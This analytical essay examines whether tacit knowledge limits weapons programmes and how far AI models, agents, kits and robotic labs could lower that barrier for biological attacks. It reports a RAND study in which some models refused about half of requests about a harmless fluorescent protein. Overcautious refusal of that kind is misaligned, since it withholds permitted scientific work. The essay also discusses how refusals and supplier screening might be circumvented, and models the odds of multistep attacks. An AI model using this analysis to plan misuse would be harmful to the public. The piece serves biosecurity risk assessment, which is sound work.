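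According to American officials, China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked, and Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. In *The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 CIA journal article, Dennis also cites press reports that China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this help hardly sped Pakistan up. If the reports are accurate, this is the best single case for the tacit-knowledge argument, because Pakistan had both a proven design and some enriched uranium. But the evidence consists of officials' remarks and newspaper stories about a secret programme.

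Iraq had money, computers, a thorough collection of the literature and much imported equipment, but after some 15 years it still had no bomb when inspectors entered following the 1991 Gulf War. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, forcing the programme onto a harder route to fissile material, and Dennis thinks the method Iraq chose would never have produced much of it.

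Governments have acted as if in-person training were valuable. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states sent their own scientists to work in foreign laboratories and then brought them home. For example, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne in the United States. These states almost never recruited foreigners for important work, and Soviet weapons scientists did not leave en masse after 1991, as Western governments had feared they would. Dennis mentions a possible exception in Iran, which appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

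Some of the record counts against the argument. The first tests of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if people could learn the skill only from those who already had it. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs also made the step faster than it had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first weapon than for later ones.

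### Could the world uninvent the bomb?

From this, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented nuclear weapons. A state that wanted them back might have the documents, but rebuilding the weapons would be more like reinventing them than copying them. They presented this idea to the general public in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

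Even if tacit knowledge were lost, people would still know that a bomb was possible, which helped every programme after the first. They could learn related skills in the nuclear power industry, and they might settle for a cruder weapon than the major states wanted. The paper therefore compares tacit knowledge to friction. The need to relearn it would slow rebuilding, perhaps for long enough that somebody would notice, but the paper still calls for controls on fissile material and for governments that see no advantage in rebuilding.

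Later writers have changed the emphasis. In *Repairing credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe how the American laboratories responded to the end of nuclear testing by rebuilding trust in their knowledge using computer models and other forms of assessment. If an institution can do that, it may be able to keep the weapon after losing the people who remember the tests, although it becomes harder to know how good the new knowledge is. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a whole weapons complex, which also includes materials and institutions.

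Dennis argues more modestly that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that a determined state with time and resources will be difficult to stop. He calls the missing skill a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. His view fits the nuclear cases better than "uninvention" does, though this isn't independent confirmation, since he draws on MacKenzie and Spinardi for much of the history.

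### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory recruited three physicists with new doctorates and no knowledge of weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Pentagon officials wanted to know how many more countries might get one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts what became known as the Nth Country Experiment. The three began in the university library, where they found that an American programme to promote civilian nuclear energy had published a lot of useful material. They handed in a design after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer eventually told them that it would have produced an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima.

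Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb, and that the real obstacle was fissile material. This is fairly persuasive for the design of a crude weapon. Three part-time years is much less than the training professional designers thought a newcomer needed, presumably because the three were not trying to make anything sophisticated. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves mention reports of undergraduates who drafted roughly workable designs from public documents.

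The three had help that a small country would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. A calculated test can't fail because of a badly made part. The designers also had the experience that the three lacked, and may have passed some of it on in their answers.

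Nobody built the bomb, and much of the disputed skill is in building it. A design specifies the finished object, but not how to make each part or what to do when a part comes out slightly wrong. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers were still handling 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system from factories asking whether a nick or scratch mattered. Staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical product, and that production workers learned to fill the gaps. For the first bombs, the people who had designed the components almost had to be present at the assembly.

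A crude device might need less tacit knowledge. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a group with fissile material could build one using readily available equipment. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the founding of Livermore, called the idea a myth. In an analysis he later co-wrote, Taylor still considered it possible but put more emphasis on the skills required, and MacKenzie and Spinardi do not rule it out. Nobody is known to have tried, so the experiment and the proliferation record are compatible. Newcomers can produce a plausible design, but states with proven designs have still needed years to build a weapon.

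### The biological programmes

The main historical evidence on biological weapons comes from people who worked in the programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former technicians, managers and scientists from the American and Soviet efforts. In the Hear This Idea interview, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, which recruited leading virologists from the local university. They had never worked on weapons, and even with training from experienced staff at another facility, they spent their first five years learning how. American veterans, whose programme had started without such teachers, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons.

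The five years with teachers were a period of training, while the twenty years without them are how long people remembered, decades later, taking to feel confident. The programmes also had different aims and worked at different times, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Her interviews show how unreliable expert opinion on this subject can be. She asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he thought it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the stages, he kept adding things they would have to know and people they would have to recruit, until he decided it was not so simple. Former American scientists did the same. One would expect this of people who no longer notice their own skill. But most projects look harder once you have to list the stages, and an interviewer with a thesis can unintentionally prompt people towards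 it.

In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), most of her explanation of why programmes lacked specialised knowledge concerns the way people ran them.

| Factor | How it held programmes back, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account |
|---|---|
| Skill | Civilian expertise did not carry over directly to weapons work, and experience with one organism helped little with another |
| Secrecy | Soviet authorities limited contact between groups, so people at one stage could not easily learn from those at another |
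| Management | Staff who feared punishment hid problems or reported false results |
| Continuity | Know-how decayed when teams broke up or stopped practising, and political or economic trouble interrupted the work |

Skill is therefore partly a result of the other three. If staff are afraid to report a failure, their colleagues cannot learn from it, so the lack of skill that a historian finds years later is partly a management problem. An outside adviser might help a group with the first row of the table, but could do little about a leader who punishes bad news.

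According to the book, the Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion over 60 years and the United States about $700 million over 27, and both got less than they had hoped for. But they were trying to meet military requirements, and a weapon that falls short of those could still kill a great many people. The US government ended its programme in 1969, so the programme's record doesn't show how far it could have gone.

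Kathleen Vogel studied why scientists find published results hard to repeat. One case in her *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) is a 2002 experiment in which a New York State laboratory made a virus from its published genetic sequence. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that an important part of the work depended on skills people had learned from one another at the bench, which the paper barely conveyed. Some commentators had taken the experiment as proof that others could now do the same by following the paper. Vogel attributes the difficulty to hands-on skill and the particular laboratory's setting, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes more about management. The two have worked together, so their agreement about tacit knowledge is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Her case also shows what one laboratory found difficult at one time, which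 may change as methods do.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo pursued both biological and chemical weapons under the same leader in the early 1990s, which allows a rare comparison between the two. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for their 2011 report, *Aum Shinrikyo*. The sect's chemical attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured many more, while its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

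A chemist with a master's degree led the sect's chemical weapons programme, and a former graduate student in the life sciences led its biological one. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the biological programme cost about $10 million over six years, so lack of money alone does not explain its failure. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect's strict hierarchy made both programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and assessed them. They concluded that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to a group that wants to kill many people.

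Aum's chemical and biological programmes shared a leader, a culture of obedience and a need for secrecy, so those things cannot by themselves explain why only the chemical programme killed people. The explanation may lie in the fields, if biology demands more tacit knowledge, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would say, or in the teams, if Aum had a better chemist than biologist. A single case is not enough to tell which. The chemical programme also had serious failures, including a large plant that never worked as its leaders intended, and police raids in 1995 ended both programmes before anyone could see whether the biologists would improve.

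### Skill, money and management

The documented cases are a biased sample, in opposite ways for nuclear and biological weapons. The nuclear histories mostly cover states that succeeded, so they show how long success took but not how many would-be programmes gave up because they lacked the skill. The biological histories mostly cover disappointments, and several became known only through defectors, inspections or police raids. A small group that learned what it needed and then lost interest would probably have left no record.

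Money is the hardest factor to separate from skill, because it pays for practice. Suppose, for illustration, that a team needs 200 attempts to learn a task. A programme that can afford 200 attempts a year will learn it in one year, while one that can afford 20 will take ten. Someone who later learns from the archive only that the programme took ten years cannot tell whether the task was hard or the budget was small. Good management is also hard to separate from skill, because a well-run team learns more from each attempt.

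Even with good documents, large, expert and well-funded teams needed years of practical work to make reliable weapons. The historical record does not show how much of that time was due to tacit knowledge, and it is a poor guide to what a small group could do if it settled for a much worse weapon than an army would accept.

The historical evidence is also mostly about documents rather than advice. Its closest equivalent to a patient adviser is the experienced staff who trained the virologists at Vector. Those virologists were already leaders in their field and still took five years, which is some evidence against the idea that good advice would quickly turn scientists into weapons makers. But they were learning to run a military facility, and nobody knows how long they would have taken without their teachers.

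## The case that missing skill can be learned, bought or automated

Someone with lower standards than the military programmes might need less skill. They might pay a company to do the difficult parts, or automate them. If any of these routes is easy, tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than the history suggests.

### How long laboratory skills take to learn

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for anything from handling a pipette to the tricks behind an obscure experiment. Some of these skills take days to learn and others take years, and treating them as one barrier makes the easy ones seem as difficult as the hard ones. The team, which has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, ranks skills by how long they take to learn.

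| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual technique | Measuring liquids, keeping things sterile and other movements with a clear result | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure | Doing every step in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it for other equipment, another scale or local conditions | Months to years |
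| Diagnosing new failures | Working out what went wrong when no document covers it | Years |

Proponents of this view accept that a lack of expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, who would need years of practice and access to mentors to acquire it. But they claim that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills, and most of their case depends on this claim. Outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because nobody should publish a detailed defence of it.

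The ranking does not match the division into weak, somatic and communal knowledge. Measuring liquids, for example, is a somatic skill but is at the easy end. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to do little to lower the somatic barrier, which is less reassuring if people can overcome much of it with a few weeks' practice. The hard end is mostly judgement, but experts can share some of their judgement as advice, and a good model might be able to give similar advice.

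Jia and colleagues argue that basic competence is widespread, citing an official estimate that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. So many graduates can hardly all be unusually gifted. But they had years of study with teachers, equipment and classmates, so we can infer little from the number about how fast someone could learn alone. Some may also have done very little laboratory work.

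Their second example is iGEM, an annual competition in which about 7,500 students, some still at school, engineer living things. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, had already used the same competition to argue the opposite. They drew on researchers who had followed individual teams, where senior academics typically gave a lot of guidance and students with a background in biology tended to do the central laboratory work. One student had hoped to do both computer modelling and laboratory work but gave up on the laboratory after a few weeks, because the project left too little time to learn the basics. The teams were trying to build something new with unreliable parts, though, which is harder than repeating a procedure that already works.

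The two groups also disagree about amateurs. Jia and colleagues mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jefferson and colleagues describe an amateur group in Manchester that found pipetting the hardest part of an experiment, and whose more experienced members said they had taken weeks to get the technique right. Jefferson and colleagues offer this as evidence that tacit knowledge is a hurdle, but SecureBio's estimate is also "weeks without supervision". The two sides roughly agree on how long the technique takes to learn and disagree about whether that is a long time. A few weeks of practice might deter a casual hobbyist, but it would hardly deter someone who had spent months planning an attack.

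These examples all involve people who kept going. To judge how hard the skills are, we would also need to know how many people tried and gave up, and nobody seems to have counted them. Jefferson and colleagues add that in amateur groups, the members who do the more sophisticated experiments tend to be trained biologists.

Many community laboratories also control what their members do. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, requires everyone who works in its wet lab to take a safety course, and a committee reviews any request to use an organism not on an approved list. Such rules might catch a suspicious project, but they would not stop anyone from learning the basics, which are the same for harmless and harmful work. The evidence therefore supports SecureBio's estimates for the easier rows of the table fairly well, but it has no bearing on whether what those rows cover is enough to do harm.

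### Kits and standard parts

The work itself can also become easier. Specialists call this deskilling, a gradual fall in the tacit knowledge that a technique demands. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, described the debate about it in his 2011 paper *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* He reported that Christopher Chyba of Princeton expected automation and commercial packaging to open advanced genetic techniques to people with only basic skills. Several older methods had already undergone a similar change, and undergraduates and even advanced school pupils could use them.

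Synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, made deskilling a goal. Some of its leaders promoted a registry of standard pieces of DNA that would fit together as predictably as electronic components. Mukunda, Oye and Mohr (2009), in *What rough beast?*, called the field's programme a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge" and considered that knowledge an important barrier to biological weapons.

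Forecasts of deskilling have often been wrong. Tucker cited Helen Anne Curry's history of plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when agricultural interests promised that amateur gardeners would soon be creating new varieties with X-rays and chemicals. The methods produced new roses and orchids but never became a hobby for amateurs. Many of the standard DNA parts behaved differently in different kinds of cell, and parts that worked separately sometimes failed in combination. Tucker concluded that deskilling was uneven, and that nobody could yet explain why some techniques became easy while others stayed hard.

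Synthetic biologists at a workshop that Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris held in London in 2014 made a more modest claim about how far engineering reduces the need for skill. According to the workshop report, standardisation and machinery make some parts of a process less dependent on a few highly trained people, but other parts still need specialist teams and people who can find faults. One comparison was with aircraft, which are made of well-understood parts, though an ordinary member of the public could not build one and run an airline with it.

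The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people who could never build an aircraft fly in them every day. Biologists rely on other people's skill in the same way when they buy a kit, which is a set of prepared ingredients with instructions for one procedure. Stevens (2013), in *Buy-ology*, found that a kit's user needs very little understanding of the process, while its manufacturer has to deal with standardisation, robustness and quality control. The skill has moved to the manufacturer rather than vanished, but this is a weak answer to a security concern, because an attacker who can buy the benefit of a skill doesn't need to have it.

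A stronger reply is that kits cover only part of the work. Stevens warns that users who do not understand a procedure may design experiments badly or misread the results. Tucker similarly argues that a kit doesn't necessarily remove the need for tacit knowledge in a particular experiment. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed people who used PCR, a common way of copying DNA, in science, medicine, industry and forensics. PCR was a stable, standard tool in many of these settings but "often problematic" in others. Anyone who uses a kit still has to decide whether the step has worked and make its result usable in the next step.

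According to the workshop report, people who promote synthetic biology need it to sound powerful, and some security specialists exaggerate the threat to attract money. The report, which was written by social scientists, adds that social scientists often stress how complicated science is in practice, which helps to justify their own role. It also notes that fears of misuse grow when people believe synthetic biologists' boldest claims about their field, and much the same could be said of AI.

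### Guidance in words

Brent and McKelvey go further than SecureBio's claim that some skills are quick to learn. They reject the assumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge at all. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they also criticize existing benchmarks for overlooking the help a model can give to people who are already skilled. They use "elements of success" for the parts of a project that a model can put into words, such as obtaining materials. They no longer count know-how as tacit once somebody can express it in words.

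Brent and McKelvey's main human example is the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011 with no formal scientific training, having learned largely from the internet. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, they consider what he did more complex than the biological techniques they are worried about. But his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices between alternatives that no instructions covered. He seems to have acquired skill by practising, so his case is evidence that a determined person can teach himself, not that skill is unnecessary.

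The case is also limited because it comes from chemistry, where Aum Shinrikyo also did better than in biology, and because it was chosen for the man's success. He succeeded without a chatbot, so the case cannot be used to measure how much one would add.

Brent and McKelvey report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task in dialogues with them. If they are right, the information barrier was already much lower by then. But such dialogues, like benchmarks, don't test whether a beginner could act on the answers.

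Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to arguments of this type in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. She objects that analysts have defined tacit knowledge narrowly, as a collection of laboratory tips that better tools could record. She agrees that some tacit knowledge fits this description, but says the unconscious skills of individuals and the communal knowledge of teams do not.

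Her other objection is that no procedure works everywhere unchanged, because water, equipment, ingredients and staff skills differ from place to place. In one Soviet case, a factory with extensive protocols and samples could not make a weapon until the people who had designed it came to help, and the factory then needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the site. She thinks that AI tools may help experts diagnose problems, but that the experts would still have to test the advice in the lab.

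This local adaptation is the fourth row of SecureBio's table. Both sides think it takes a long time, so the question is whether an attacker would have to do much of it. The Soviet factory's three years are a poor guide to adapting a small procedure in one room, because the factory was trying to produce a military weapon at scale. However, Jia and colleagues write only about laboratory procedures. They could be right about those even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that assessments stop at this early stage and that each later stage of making a weapon needs different skills.

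Adapting a protocol to local conditions is also less of an obstacle for someone using a model than for someone following printed instructions. The user can describe the local water and equipment and ask what to change, though a beginner may leave out an important detail and the model may be wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that chatbots often gave incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, so missing skill was not the only thing holding those beginners back.

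### Paying other people

A group that lacks a skill can hire somebody who has it. Tucker considers whether a terrorist group might bribe or coerce a whole team of scientists. An experienced scientist would bring every kind of individual know-how, including the judgement that takes years to develop. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have answered that even a hand-picked team would have to adapt its methods to a new place, and that its members might not cooperate. A group can't buy communal knowledge in the same way, because a team of strangers has yet to develop it. Each recruit also adds to the risk that someone will go to the police.

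Contract services let customers buy the result of a skill instead of hiring someone who has it. For example, a customer can order DNA online and receive it by post within days or weeks. The customer doesn't need the explicit or tacit knowledge involved in making DNA, but still has to know what to order and what to do with it. Jefferson and colleagues put the price in 2014 at about 30 US cents per base pair, or rung of the DNA ladder, which had hardly fallen since 2008. At the time, even specialist companies could not easily make every sequence.

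Buying a service also exposes the customer to an outside check, because the supplier sees the order. In the United States this check has depended on a voluntary framework. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a regular review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that two senators introduced a bill in February 2026 that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities. Some analysts doubt that the bill's screening method would catch everything. Still, buying materials takes less skill than making them, but the buyer has to deal with more strangers and get past the supplier.

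Buying equipment secretly can increase the skill a project needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that export controls push covert programmes to collect equipment from many sources. The pieces may not work together, and making them compatible takes further experiments.

### Laboratories run by robots

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that they had connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where machines carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. They used the model to look for a cheaper mixture of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. The protein was a harmless fluorescent one that scientists use as a standard test, and its glow is easy for a machine to measure.

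GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and software checked that each design was complete and translated it into instructions for the machines. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that each instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, had its own cart, and that robotic arms and rails moved the samples between them. GPT-5 then interpreted the measurements and designed the next batch. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments over six months and cut the protein's cost to $422 a gram, a saving of 40% according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

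The robots replaced a somatic skill, the accurate handling of small volumes of liquid. They may also have replaced some judgement, because a scientist who can test only a few mixtures needs a good sense of which ones to try, whereas this system averaged about 200 experiments a day. OpenAI claims that iteration, or repeated trial and correction, is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences. If so, a machine that can repeat an experiment cheaply could make up for a lack of experience. The result supports this for one well-understood reaction, in which the robots varied the ingredients but did not have to learn a new technique.

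During the experiments, people mostly just prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' paper. But people had also built the carts and written the control software, which means that much of the skill now came from the supplier, as it does with a kit.

Experts interviewed for the NTI review called cloud laboratories "monomodular", meaning they automate particular workflows but cannot switch between tasks as a human researcher can. NTI still saw a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically carry out. It also predicted that automated cycles of design and testing might remove the need for wet-lab expertise altogether within two to five years. That forecast is based on interviews, and NTI says automation has so far changed less than some people expected.

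The check on GPT-5's designs ensured they were properly specified. Such a check can catch a missing quantity, but a properly specified experiment can still have a harmful purpose. The laboratory's operator has to judge the purpose by asking who the customer is and what the experiment is for. An attacker with a private robotic laboratory would avoid those questions, but would need money and someone able to keep the machines working.

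### Software agents and cameras

RAND has tested how much of the computer work surrounding an experiment can be done by AI agents, which are models that can operate software and take a series of actions towards a goal. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had seven agents choose and operate specialised biological software. The agents could manage the first interactions, which the researchers say could lower the expertise barrier for users. These steps mostly require explicit or weak know-how, such as which program suits a problem and how to get it to run. Getting a useful design out of a program takes much more than starting it, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing that ability separately.

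In another RAND study, *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide*, Brady, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models, acting as agents, could prepare DNA designs for a simulated benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Older models consistently overlooked one small requirement, an omission that would have made their designs useless. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro reliably met it, and their designs passed every criterion, including expert review (results summarised in *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis*, 2026).

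The oversight would have been easy to correct once noticed. It resembles the laser builders' wire, a small detail that ruins the result but that an experienced person would spot. Newer models avoided the oversight without hands-on instruction, which is some evidence that the barrier posed by weak tacit knowledge can erode from one generation of models to the next.

The researchers also tested one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein in a real laboratory. Bacteria carrying it glowed green, and the agent's procedure needed only minor changes. But somebody had to do the laboratory work and know which changes to make. The study also tested only one method of assembling DNA and supplied some components in advance, so the agents had fewer decisions to make than a scientist starting from scratch.

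Several models refused every request that involved a virus, and two of them also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. Developers build refusal into their models as an outside check. Brady and colleagues warn against relying on it because they made no serious attempt to get around the refusals. They add that a person working with an agent would find this easier.

Visual guidance could help with the part of the work that these agents cannot do. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory techniques since 2006. Tucker saw this as a sign that tacit knowledge was becoming more important, because the films show subtle details that text leaves out. The films also pass on some of that knowledge without a laboratory visit, but they do not respond to a viewer's mistakes. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial got something closer to a response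 by sending photographs to a chatbot.

A model connected to a headset or a camera above the bench could in principle watch continuously and interrupt. It would be most useful for weak knowledge, including slips that people don't notice themselves making, such as the technician's late timer. Like the adviser on camera in the bakery, it could not smell or feel anything, and the beginner would still have to practise. Of all the methods here, this one leaves the most work to the person and involves the fewest outsiders, since no supplier has to fill an order. The company that runs the model might notice a suspicious request, but nobody else may see it if the model runs on the user's own computer.

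### Computer intrusion

Breaking into computers is a useful contrast because an AI system can do the whole job. An agent can look for a weakness, write code to exploit it, run the code and read the result, all without physical labor or materials. Human intruders have tacit knowledge too, but an agent that can do what they do does not have to teach it to anyone, so the person directing it may need little more than access and a goal.

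Researchers can also test the whole job safely by giving an agent a simulated network to attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests on AI models.

Performance in a simulation does not predict performance in real attacks, since real defenders may react in ways the simulation leaves out. But models have also succeeded on real software. NTI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in code that people use, and that the company released it only to vetted partners.

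An equivalent test in biology would have to include a person at the bench, or a robot that could replace them, and end with something dangerous. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so any estimate of an attacker's chances has to combine results from separate parts of the task, such as a model's advice and a beginner's success at a harmless procedure.

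## How missing skill lowers the odds of a long task

The simplest way to combine results from separate parts of a task is to multiply them. If somebody has to complete every step, and their chance at each step does not depend on how the others went, their chance of finishing is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first step and k is the number of steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps with a 50% chance each, which someone would get through less than 1% of the time. She concludes that an LLM that helps with only some of the steps would leave the overall odds extremely low.

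The odds of completing a long task depend on which steps AI helps with. The table shows an abstract task of five steps, and a person working without AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at each.

| Help from AI | Chance of finishing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | |
| Raises one step to 70% | 4.4% | 1.4-fold |
| Raises every step to 70% | 16.8% | 5.4-fold |

Gains multiply just as the chances do, so raising the chance of success at each of five steps by a factor of 1.4 makes finishing about 5.4 times as likely (1.4⁵). Modest help with every step can therefore raise the chance of finishing more than excellent help with one, since even making one of these steps certain would only double that chance.

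If the task has a sixth step, with a 2% chance of success, that the assistant can't help with, the chance of finishing is 0.06% without AI and 0.34% with the assistant's help on the other five steps. Even if the assistant made those five certain, the chance of finishing would be only 2%. That limit holds even if the steps are not independent, because nobody can finish the task more often than they complete its hardest step.

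Even with the bottleneck, the assistant multiplies the chance of finishing by 5.4, the same ratio as without the sixth step. A study of only the five easier steps could therefore get the ratio for the whole task right without showing whether anyone could finish it.

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, applied the formula to an OpenAI study in which 100 people used the internet to answer five planning tasks, and half also had a chatbot. Experts had marked the answers for accuracy out of ten. Walsh treated the marks as chances of success and multiplied them to get an overall chance of about 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. An average gain of 28% per task produces this 3.4-fold increase. He presents the exercise as theoretical, and its serious weakness is that accuracy marks are not chances of success. A plan that scores five out of ten may never work if it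 leaves out something essential. He also notes that OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so the multiplication may have magnified noise.

### Trying again

Few people give up after one failure. If each try at a step has a chance p of success, and someone can afford n tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 10% chance per try and ten tries, this comes to 65%. Ten tries at the 2% bottleneck would raise it to 18%.

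The formula assumes that tries are independent. Suppose instead that one beginner in ten has the knack of a step and always succeeds, while the other nine never do. The average success rate per try is again 10%, but after ten tries still only 10% of beginners have succeeded, because the other nine keep making the same mistake. AI agents behave somewhat like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. People can learn from a failed try, so their later tries may go better than the formula predicts, especially if somebody explains what went wrong.

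The formula also assumes that people know when a try has failed. Imagine a beginner who notices only half of their failures and unknowingly builds on the rest, which ruins the whole task. If d is the share of failures they notice, their chance of completing the step properly is

p × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r), where r = d × (1 − p).

With the same 10% chance per try and up to ten tries, this beginner succeeds 18% of the time instead of 65%. If an assistant taught them to notice 80% of their failures, they would succeed 34% of the time, even with no improvement in manual skill.

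Olvera points out that testing can cause risk and delay, but that people who skip it may discover a failure three steps later and have to repeat those steps as well as the one that failed.

### Where the assumptions fail

Success at one step is rarely independent of success at the others, because someone who is good at one step tends to be good at the rest. Suppose that half the people who attempt the five-step task have a 90% chance at each step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at every step is 50%, as in the table, but about 30% finish rather than 3%, and nearly all of them are from the more skilled half. Multiplying group averages therefore underestimates the share who finish, in this case by a factor of almost ten.

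*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by defining the chance at each step only for people of a given skill level who have completed all the earlier steps. In the example, 50% of people complete the first step, and 82% of those complete the second, because most of the weaker half have dropped out. Multiplying these chances gives the exact chance of completing the whole sequence, whether or not the steps are independent. They are harder to measure, because researchers have to follow the same people through every step, and few may be left by the end.

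An attacker may also be able to bypass a step. If there are several independent routes and the attacker can try them all, the retry formula applies, with a different chance for each route. For example, if a step has a 2% chance of success and an alternative route has a 30% chance, trying both gives a 31% chance. Anterola and colleagues warn that a calculation with only one route understates the chance of success wherever others exist. Buying the result of a step has a similar effect, but the attacker must then get past the supplier.

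Removing steps also changes who is likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a chain of steps in which powerful actors are rare but have a better chance at each step. In this model, when there are many steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As steps are removed, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Suppose 1,000 beginners each have a 30% chance of completing each step, and one expert team has a 90% chance. On a ten-step task, the team has a 35% chance of finishing, while the expected number of successful beginners is 0.006. On a three-step task, the expected number of successful beginners rises to 27.

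Teams can give each step to a specialist. If five specialists each had an 80% chance of completing their own step, the team would finish 33% of the time. If each of the four handovers between them worked only 90% of the time, this would fall to 21%. An estimate based on one person's success rates is therefore too low for a good team. Multiplying the specialists' rates gives too high an estimate if it ignores communal knowledge or leaves out any other necessary step.

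Scoring every step as a pass or a fail can make the estimated odds of completing a task too high or too low. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges that its models score steps this way and so miss partial successes that change the odds later on. A beginner might pass one step with a poor result that spoils the next, or fail so narrowly that a small correction would be enough. The paper also discusses steps that attackers can already complete without AI. AI help can't raise the success rate of such a step, but it may improve the groundwork for a later one, and the modeller then has to count the benefit at the later step.

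### A test on software tasks

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied a version of the product model to harmless computer work, using METR's results for AI agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering. The agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of the one-hour tasks will finish a quarter of the two-hour ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks. The rule predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15 minutes.

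Ord changed his mind in 2026 and now thinks agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao argues that a curve of success against task length cannot show this, because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the easy ones, so the failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. The second step in the earlier example looked easier than the first for the same reason. Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations, but Zhao's own results from repeated runs depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

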